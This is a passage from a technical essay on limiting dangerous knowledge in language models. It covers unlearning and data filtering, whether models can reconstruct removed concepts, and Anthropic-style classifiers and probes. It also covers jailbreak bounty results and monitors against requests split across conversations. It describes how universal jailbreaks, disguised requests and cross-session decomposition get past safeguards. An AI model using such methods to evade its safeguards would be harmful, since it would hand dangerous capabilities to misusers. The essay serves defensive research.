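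The one in ten users who can describe the removed knowledge are also the most likely to have managed without the model. This strengthens the case for removal when the worry is about novices, who gain little from a model if they must supply the expertise themselves, but weakens it when the worry is about skilled groups, who mainly want the model's speed and labour.

Filtering out knowledge protects far less when the literature on a subject is public than when it is scarce, because users can more easily find what is missing. A textbook definition takes one search to find, so removing it achieves little against anyone who knows what to look for. Material that took experts many months to collect is harder to replace. The experiments on further training support this, since the computing needed to undo a filter cost less than $100, while the WMDP material cost over $200,000.

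Removal may also make the other safeguards more effective. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a refusal can inform a user by confirming that a request could lead to something dangerous. A model that lacks the information can reveal less. Rathi and Radford add that a capable model without knowledge of a subject would have to reason at length to compensate, and that this written reasoning would give a classifier much more evidence than a short, fluent answer. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it applies only where the provider runs the classifier. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the classifier out, which makes the missing information the only obstacle.

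## When the model joins the parts by itself

Users who can describe a removed concept can restore it through the prompt, but others depend on the model to work it out. The model might do this during training, from hints left in the data, or while answering, from permitted parts and the user's stated goal.

### Hints scattered over the training data

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn a fact that no single training document contains. They gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict their distances and directions from cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One exact distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second distance usually narrows the location to two points, and a third shows which point is right, which is enough to identify City 50337 as Paris.

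The models trained on about 5,000 slightly noisy examples per city. The researchers then asked them what City 50337 was, giving no distances in the prompt and allowing no written reasoning. The models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When given a choice of foods from neighbouring countries, they assigned an average probability of 57% to the right one. A model without this fine-tuning essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably identified the city during training rather than while answering.

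Other tasks gave similar results. Models worked out from pairs of numbers such as 19 and 6 that a function divides by three and rounds down. They could often write the function's definition or compute its inverse. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them.

However, the ability was unreliable, and the models often failed on more complicated functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that a dangerous subject would require. The training data was also unusually favourable, with thousands of examples about a few hidden things. Hints in an ordinary training collection would be rarer and mixed with irrelevant text, although the collection's variety might help.

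Later studies found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, including one that always answers in German. When they showed it sample answers, it reliably named only the German-speaking chatbot.

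The filtering experiments are some evidence that models can't easily piece together a whole subject from hints. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did no better than chance on the study's stricter biology test, so any hints the filter missed were not enough to supply the missing knowledge. Those models were small, though, and a larger one might infer more from the same text.

### Linking facts without written reasoning

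A provider has a chance to notice a model assembling something forbidden if the model reasons in writing, so it matters how much a model can assemble without writing anything down.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models facts about invented people. For instance, the models learned from separate training examples that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They recalled the individual facts perfectly. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, they usually answered correctly if they reasoned step by step, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

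The order in which a model stores facts might explain part of this, but probably not all of it. The layers work in sequence, so the model has to find Hay before it can look up her birthplace. If the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the marriage, the model has already passed it by the time it finds Hay. But a random arrangement would put the facts in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced one model to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed.

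Models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one from their original training. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, they could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Models learn most of the permitted parts of a forbidden subject in their original training, so their total failure with two new facts probably understates how well they can combine those parts.

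How well models combine facts they already know depends heavily on the kind of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together during training. The best results were about 80% when the linking fact was a country and 5% when it was a year.

Newer models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%, though there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores, because users can't turn its reasoning off. Every model was at or near chance with four steps.

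Part of Gemini's success came from adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which raised its two-step score from 46% to 60%. The numbers contain no information about the answer and don't show a reader how the model deduced it, but processing the extra text gives the model more room for computation.

Research on models trained from scratch suggests that this kind of reasoning is hard to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the training data it requires grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, barely learned to link two facts about birth years even when the prompt stated both. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard model could answer almost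 no two-step questions if the person or thing linking the two facts had not appeared in any two-step training example. A modified design could answer such questions, but it lost much of this ability when trained on every word, as language models normally are, instead of only on the answers.

A provider that reads a model's reasoning may therefore miss a deduction of two or three steps. On this evidence, the model would still have to write out a procedure with dozens of steps.

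### Twenty algorithms removed

Written reasoning gives a model a much better chance of rebuilding a concept. Zhao, Luo and colleagues tested this with 20 classic computer science algorithms in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They made three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn one algorithm at a time, then gave them a programming problem that called for it.

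One of the algorithms is Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest route from one place to every other. Suppose roads lead from town A to B (10 km) and to C (5 km), from C to B (2 km) and to E (9 km), and from B to D (1 km). The algorithm first records B at 10 km and C at 5 km. It then takes the nearest town it has not yet dealt with, C, and checks the roads from there. B is now only 7 km away, and E is 14 km away. The next nearest is B, which puts D at 8 km. Each check applies the rule

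distance to v = min(current distance to v, distance to u + length of the road from u to v)

where u is the town just chosen. No road has a negative length, so a detour through a more distant town can never shorten the route to the nearest one, and each chosen town's distance is final.

The parts are ordinary: adding, comparing, keeping a list and repeating a step. An older method, Bellman–Ford, uses the same rule but rechecks every road repeatedly. With 1,000 towns and a road between almost every pair, it can take around a billion steps, compared with about a million for Dijkstra's algorithm. The programming problem's time limit ruled out Bellman–Ford, so the model had to find the idea of always going to the nearest town next.

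Unlearning began with fine-tuning the models to answer questions about the algorithm as if they didn't know it. Reinforcement learning followed, in which another language model judged each answer and gave

r = 1 if the answer is readable and reveals nothing about the algorithm, and otherwise r = 0

The questions covered both the uses of a named algorithm and the algorithm needed for a given problem. Training on other material was meant to preserve the models' general abilities. Afterwards, each model revealed no knowledge of the removed algorithm in 90% to 96% of its answers to test questions, averaged over the algorithms.

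For each algorithm, the models made 128 attempts without a hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a full step-by-step explanation in words. The general hint for Dijkstra's algorithm was to choose the closest unvisited place at each step and use it to update the distances to its neighbours. In each attempt, a model could run code and revise its program over up to 20 rounds. After a failed submission, a copy of the same model generated feedback on what had gone wrong. The researchers also checked accepted programs by hand.

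The table gives the share of the 20 algorithms that each model recovered at least once, with the average share of successful attempts in brackets:

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95% (80.7%) | 50% (30.1%) | 65% (38.8%) | 100% (72.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85% (38.0%) | 30% (6.6%) | 45% (13.3%) | 80% (46.6%) |
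| Gemma-4-12B | 100% (80.3%) | 55% (35.2%) | 70% (40.5%) | 100% (73.2%) |

The results with step-by-step hints confirm that a user who can describe a removed method can largely restore it. Without hints, there were nine algorithms that no model recovered. The models did worse on harder algorithms. On a programming website's difficulty scale from 1 to 8, the models between them recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3 and none of the six rated 4 to 7.

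The one easy algorithm they never recovered is a very short method for finding the winner of an election in which one candidate has more than half the votes. It stores only one name and one number. It adds one to the number when the next vote is for the stored name and subtracts one when it isn't. When the number is zero, it switches to the name on the next vote. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved this problem in 96.1% of attempts before unlearning, in none afterwards, and in all attempts once it had the step-by-step hint.

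The model could count and compare throughout, so it had every part of the concept. A concept can follow logically from what a model knows even if the model can't derive it in practice.

An algorithm listed as "never recovered" might still be recoverable. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, all 128 would fail about 28% of the time, so a user who could make thousands of attempts might do better than the table suggests. Longer attempts helped less than additional ones. With comments from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate rose from 20.5% to 36.6%, but it recovered the same number of algorithms. Its revisions apparently improved its initial idea more often than they produced a new one.

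### Two attempts at Dijkstra's algorithm

After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Dijkstra's algorithm without a hint in 55.5% of attempts, down from 100%. In one successful attempt, it first submitted a program that treated every road as equally long, and then Bellman–Ford, which was too slow. The comments explained both failures. In the fourth round, the model worked out that it could scan all the remaining places for the nearest one, and its program passed.

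In a failed attempt, the model kept returning to Bellman–Ford for 20 rounds. In the tenth round, it considered the missing idea, processing places in order of distance, but rejected it as part of a different algorithm. It ended by suggesting that the time limit might be a mistake.

The successes are weaker evidence of reinvention than they appear, because unlearning had removed this algorithm less completely than the others in all three models. About 28% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers to test questions still revealed it. Gemma-4-12B solved the problem in 88.3% of attempts after unlearning, up from 52.3% before, so unlearning had evidently changed how that model approached the problem as well as what it could recall.

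### Blocking only the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried a much simpler intervention, which left the models' parameters unchanged and only stopped them from writing the names of algorithms. A language model gives every possible next token a score, zᵢ, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its probability zero. The researchers did this for tokens that begin the names of the target algorithm and others like it, including misspellings. For Dijkstra's algorithm in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, they blocked 42 tokens.

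Across four models with up to 31 billion parameters, the average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points, probably because a model's own text influences what it writes next. Once the model has written "Dijkstra", the code that usually follows that name in the training data becomes more probable. Without the name, the model has to work from a description of the method or write the code directly.

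The effect depended on the algorithm. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate with Dijkstra's algorithm fell only from 100% to 93%, and in its reasoning it described choosing the nearest place without naming the method. Its success rate fell from 69.5% to zero with Stoer–Wagner, a harder algorithm for splitting a network in two by cutting connections with the lowest total weight. In one case it instead added up the weights of the connections to each single point, which is simpler but doesn't always give the right answer.

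Some of the decline came from damage to ordinary writing, because the blocked tokens included single letters and the beginnings of common words. Scores on general tests also fell, by 3.7 points in programming and 6.0 in mathematics. These declines are much smaller than the 23.2-point decline, so the models had probably relied on the names to retrieve methods they remembered. Solving a problem easily therefore does not prove that a model could work out the solution.

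Blocking names is nevertheless a poor way to suppress a concept. With the names blocked, the models still solved the problems for 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, down from 98.8%. Success rates fell less for the two larger models (19% and 21%) than for the smaller models in the same families (28% and 39%).

### Too much knowledge left, or too little freedom to use it

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, since any leftover knowledge of the algorithms would help them. This is reasonable for the successes, because unlearning often suppresses a fact without removing it, and no one has compared these models with models that never trained on the algorithms.

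But the training may also have made the models worse at inventing the algorithms. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge had to treat a correct explanation of the central mechanism as a disclosure, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. Reinforcement learning therefore discouraged the reasoning that the later test required. The researchers kept the programming problems out of the unlearning data, and the models could still write the algorithms when hints explained them. Their success with hints shows that they could follow a description, but not that they could still find the idea themselves as easily as before.

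A model may also fail because unlearning damaged its general abilities. After Gemma-4-12B unlearned a method for reversing a text-compression step, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6%, though most of the other declines were much smaller. The models were small by 2026 standards, and Zhao and colleagues don't know whether their findings extend to larger ones.

### Unlearning as a test of discovery

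Robert Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, had proposed this kind of experiment for a different purpose, to test whether AI models discover things or only recombine what they remember. A researcher would choose a known result and remove its "forget-closure" from the model, meaning the result itself, its paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it and the chains of reasoning that could restore it. The model would then have to derive the result again from basic axioms and tools, and a proof checker or hidden tests would judge the answer.

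Yang's paper reports no experiments, and its definition is hard to apply. If the remaining axioms imply the result, they are part of a chain that could restore it. Removing everything that leads to the result would make the test impossible to pass, so someone must decide which knowledge counts as a starting point and which as an intermediate step. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by targeting the algorithm and leaving the more basic ideas alone.

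The same experiment can test both discovery and removal, but researchers hope for opposite results in each case. If a model derives a removed theorem, it has passed a test of discovery, but the result also shows that removal would not have kept the theorem from the model's users.

### Models that learned only from old books

Training a model on text from before a discovery avoids the uncertainties of unlearning. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when digital computers did not exist. They gave it and similar models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones.

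Given 100 tries at each problem, the models solved a few, but far fewer than models trained on the web, and results improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus sign.

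Keeping later knowledge out is hard even here. The model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War, because books with wrong dates or modern introductions can get past the filter. Anyone removing a dangerous subject from training data faces the same problem.

A smaller project, GPT-1900, trained models on text from before 1900 and then used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason about experiments that contradict the physics of that time. One version scored 0.58 on the project's physics test, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, and a later one did better. This is weak evidence of independent discovery because the training directed the models towards the relevant experiments and, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model's data included some text from after 1900.

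### Results that nobody had written down

Evidence from small models and old books suggests that a model usually doesn't recover a missing idea. But Zhao and colleagues point to two systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, that have beaten the best known human-designed methods on some tasks. In both, a language model proposes programs and an automatic test scores them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used FunSearch to find a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any known before. (A cap set is a set of grid points with no three in a line.) Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's algorithm, one of the nine that the unlearned models never recovered, needs 7 × 7 = 49 when applied twice.

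Those results weren't in any training data when the systems found them. A model can therefore still find a result that has been left out of its training data, and a developer can't assume that a filter that worked on a small model will work on a much stronger one.

The mathematical results don't show that a strong model could recover any removed subject. The models had trained on the literature around each problem, whereas a broad filter removes much of the literature around a dangerous subject. But a developer who wants to keep dual-use knowledge has to leave some of that literature in. Both systems also had to discard most of their attempts.

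A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful when a computer can pick out its successes. A proof checker can reject a false proof, and a set of tests can reject most faulty programs, so a user who can state the goal can let the model keep trying and doesn't need to understand the method. Laboratory work has no such check, so a user without expertise would have to try the model's many proposals in the lab to find the right one.

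## Judging an answer together with its conversation

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can check each answer before the user receives it, regardless of whether the model learned the content in training, took it from the prompt or worked it out. But the answer alone may not be enough to judge by. "It is big and has stripes" could describe a tiger or a deckchair, and a checker needs to see the question to tell which. Anthropic first built filters that checked requests and answers separately, then replaced them with one that checks both together.

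### Filters trained from written rules

The earlier design begins with a list of rules in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The rules name permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones. In the toy world, they might forbid explaining how to recognise a tiger and permit explaining what cats eat. Naming permitted subjects helps keep the filters from blocking everything near the forbidden subject.

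A language model without refusal training then writes requests that fall under each rule, along with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers create more examples by translating and rephrasing these, adding known jailbreaks, and having a model invent new attacks. They train two classifiers on all of these examples and on ordinary harmless text. If the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for real misuse.

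One classifier reads the user's request. The other reads only the answer, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes a threshold, so users can read an answer while the model is still writing it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in a prototype and offered them up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because a novice attempting a complicated process needs many answers and can't check them. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. One report that seemed to succeed had benefited from a software error that let text continue after the classifier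 had flagged it.

The prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions. A more practical version stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults) still found one universal jailbreak.

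### One classifier for both sides

Filters that each received only one side of the exchange could miss content that was scattered through a request or reworded in an answer. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about encodings concerns a filter of this kind, which receives only the output.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried an exchange classifier. It first judges the request alone, then judges the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time together with the conversation so far. The researchers reused the kind of classifier that had checked requests, without training it specifically for this task.

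Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against the separate filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers reported that these took 27 hours on average to find. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

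The rate of failures per query fell by more than half, but two failures are weak evidence. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four failures, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. With the two later versions included, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is fairly good evidence of an improvement, although the guarded models, the test questions and the rewards also changed. Context may not explain all of the improvement, because the exchange classifier is also larger than the filter that used to check answers.

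### A cheap check before an expensive one

The larger classifier also made the system about 50% more expensive to run. The next version saved money by running a small classifier on every exchange and passing only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because each alarm leads only to another check.

If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the larger one costs c₂, and a share q of exchanges goes on to the larger one, the average cost is

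c₁ + q × c₂

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If c₂ is 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so any large further reduction had to come from a first check that used less compute. With newer classifiers and more efficient software, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the first exchange classifier.

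Testers found five serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the first exchange classifier. No single method produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A low count in a bounty therefore depends on who took part as well as on the safeguard.

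### Probes on the model's activations

The cheapest check reuses work that the model has already done. The model computes activations for every token as it writes, and a linear probe, like the ones Shrivastava and Holtzman used to find refused knowledge, can turn them into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all the model's layers at the current token. The expression w · a multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

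For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found earlier, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

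A single token can score high by accident, and one such spike could stop a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the raw scores, z = w · a + b, over the latest 16 tokens before applying σ:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "striped" scores 5 in an answer about deckchairs, and the 15 tokens before it score −3 each. A score of 5 alone would mean a 99% probability of harm, but the average over all 16 tokens is −2.5, which means about 8%. In a passage that describes a tiger, all 16 tokens might score 2, and the probability would be 88%. Windows shorter or much longer than 16 tokens worked less well. When the probe is in use, the system replaces the window with a running average, which requires storing only one number.

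Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same paragraph about cats, after which one moves on to tigers and is labelled harmful, while the other moves on to cat food and is labelled harmless. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token in proportion to e^z̄, where z̄ is the token's average score, so a token with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The probe can then score the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in the exchange about cat food raises the loss a great deal.

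Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than alone. In the final system, the probe checks everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The system then combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the added check probably helps legitimate users too.

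The table compares the four systems. Computing cost is a percentage of the cost of the separate filters.

| System | Serious failures found | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small and larger classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

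Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to discover. No method got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The system costs about one-fortieth as much to run as the first exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. That comparison is generous to the final system, because the separate filters in the table refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, in which case the rate of false refusals is lower than 0.05%.

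### What disguise costs the user

Even when a disguised request gets past a filter, the model may answer it badly, because it has to decode the request and disguise its answer as well as solve the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect of two disguises on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four answer options each. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right without a disguise, 32.3% with the first disguise and 49% with the second. Guessing gives 25%, so the first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

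The errors compound for a novice who can't tell which answers are wrong. If a project needs five independent facts, and the model gets each right 74.2% of the time, all five are right about 22% of the time. At 49% accuracy, this falls to 3%, and at 32.3% to 0.4%.

A developer can't rely on this penalty. It differed a great deal between the two disguises, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that reduce answer quality less. More capable models may also handle disguises better. And the penalty doesn't apply to someone who asks undisguised questions about permitted parts. That person has to know what to ask and how to combine the answers, but each answer can be as good as the model can make it.

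### The same design on stronger models

Anthropic adapted the combination of probe and classifier to detect cyberattacks for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It weighted the training data towards long tasks carried out by AI agents, because these make widespread abuse possible. Most of Anthropic's services send a flagged request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it.

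Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports a test closely related to recombination. An automated attacker, built on a Claude model without refusal training, had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short hacking task, and could split the task into smaller pieces. It succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards. Outside testers at 10a Labs spent about 20 hours attacking very similar safeguards without success. They found that the classifiers detected both individual risky words and the broader pattern once enough pieces appeared together.

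The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got further. Within a few hours, it found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to help with several steps of a longer task, but not reliably with a whole one. It was still testing when the model came out. By then, Anthropic's public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak. But its participants had no programming access to the model, so they couldn't automate their attacks as heavily as a well-equipped group might.

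The filters have since needed repairs. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because of a jailbreak technique. The model returned in July with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

People also disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model's safeguards shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale that rates jailbreaks first by uplift, which is how much further they take attackers than the tools they already have. A jailbreak with no uplift gets the lowest rating. For the rest, the rating also depends on how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how much effort it takes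 to use and how easily attackers can find it.

Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5, so the stronger protection also blocks many legitimate requests that merely resemble dangerous ones. At launch, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards as strong as the previous model's, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If so, many of the earlier blocks prevented no harm.

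A model can also take a whole conversation into account without a filter. Anthropic had policy experts review conversations with Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the added safeguards. In one test, a simulated user asked for the components of an influence campaign one at a time, and Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the user had assembled from the earlier ones. Safety training can evidently cover some combinations of requests within a conversation. The reviewers considered the refusals a clear strength but gave no figure for how often the model declines in such cases.

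### Parts gathered in other conversations

The model can join the parts for a user only if they are in the conversation or in the model's own knowledge. The exchange classifier receives the same conversation as the model and can stop the combined answer as the model writes it. It could even flag a series of questions about cats, size and stripes when no answer mentions a tiger. The bounty results provide little evidence of how well it would catch such a series, because the graders scored answers by the forbidden detail they contained, and a collection of harmless answers about cats would score close to zero.

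The classifier loses its advantage when the user asks the questions in three separate conversations and combines the answers on paper. It scores each conversation separately, so, like safety training, it misses the concept that the answers form together.

Suppose 10,000 people a day ask which animals have stripes, all in the same words, and one of them is using the answer to piece together the concept of a tiger. A threshold strict enough to stop that person also stops the other 9,999. The provider can tell them apart only by comparing their conversations.

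## Watching requests across conversations and accounts

A stateful monitor makes that comparison by keeping a record of earlier requests and identifying which ones relate to the new one. Someone who asks about cats on Monday, large animals on Tuesday and stripes on Wednesday might pass a check of each request but fail a check of all three together.

The record may contain the requests themselves, a summary, a running score or embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest way to group requests is by conversation or account, but a monitor can also group similar requests from different people. The monitor acts when a group of requests passes a threshold for suspicion, or when the next answer would complete something forbidden.

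A monitor that groups too few requests together never has all the parts of the concept in one place. If it groups too many, it combines questions from unrelated users and detects a concept that none of them was trying to rebuild.

### When one conversation holds everything

Watching requests is easiest when one user asks for every part in the same conversation. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors, which judge a user's requests cumulatively as they arrive. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues describe such monitors as effective when the whole history is visible within one conversation.

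Later work on the same data supports this. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks that Chen's team had split into steps. A language model acted them out as an AI agent with tools, and monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5.

An AUC ignores when the alarm comes. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, W, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful to the action that completes the goal. A good monitor should

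maximise P(first alarm falls in W, if the record is harmful)

while keeping P(any alarm, if the record is harmless) ≤ 0.1

All 17 monitor set-ups did poorly at this on the split tasks. A monitor that reacts after the user has received the description of a tiger is too late to prevent it, and one that reacts to the first question about cats blocks a permitted part. The 10% limit is also generous. It may suit a provider that sends alarms to human reviewers, but not one that refuses every request that raises an alarm.

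Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, trained a monitor called TurnGate to get the timing right. It receives the conversation so far, the new question and the answer that the model has drafted but not yet delivered. If xₜ stands for all of this at turn t, and g for the forbidden goal, then Suff(xₜ, g) is 1 when the information would be enough for a capable person to achieve g, and 0 otherwise. The right moment to block is

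t* = the first t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

When a user asks about cats, then size, then stripes, t* is 3. But if the drafted third answer says only that many animals have patterned coats, the conversation doesn't describe a tiger, and the monitor doesn't need to block the answer. A monitor that receives only the questions can't distinguish this case from one where the third answer completes the description.

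TurnGate's training penalises blocking too early, blocking too late and blocking harmless conversations. In one version, the penalty for an early block at turn t is proportional to 1 − t/t*. If t* is 4, blocking at turn 3 incurs a quarter of the full penalty and blocking at turn 1 incurs three quarters.

The training and test data contain 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity, and the harmless ones use the same technical vocabulary. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detects harmful intent substantially better than earlier monitors, keeps false refusals low, and carries over to other subjects and models. The dialogues grew from only 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting requests, so they are less varied than 16,000 independently written dialogues would be. Blocking at t* also leaves the user with every earlier answer, so it achieves little if the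 last part is common knowledge, such as which animals have stripes.

Monitors can also misjudge very long histories. *Paranoid Monitors* (2026), a study of supervising a single AI agent, found that standard monitors rated harmless behaviour as more suspicious than harmful behaviour in records of more than 30,000 tokens. It also found that extracting the facts before judging them corrected this.

### Matching requests from strangers

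A monitor that follows only one conversation cannot combine parts that arrive through different accounts. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which the provider has no reliable information about who sent any request.

Their system stores two embeddings of every request, along with its decision. One embedding captures the literal meaning. The other comes from an encoder trained to place parts of the same harmful goal close together, even if their wording has nothing in common. The training loss for one such part, i, is

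Lᵢ = −average over p of log( e^(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σⱼ e^(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) )

Here z is a request's embedding, the product zᵢ · zₚ measures how similar two embeddings are, and τ is a constant. The index p covers the other parts of the same goal, while j covers all other requests in the training batch. The loss falls as the embeddings for parts of one goal move closer together and further from those of other requests. Harmless requests appear only in the sum over j, so training pushes them away from the harmful clusters without pulling them towards each other.

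When a new request arrives, TwinGate first searches for an earlier one with almost the same literal meaning and, if it finds one, repeats the earlier decision. This protects common harmless questions. Otherwise, it uses the second kind of embedding to compare the request with earlier ones and blocks it if it is close enough to any one of them.

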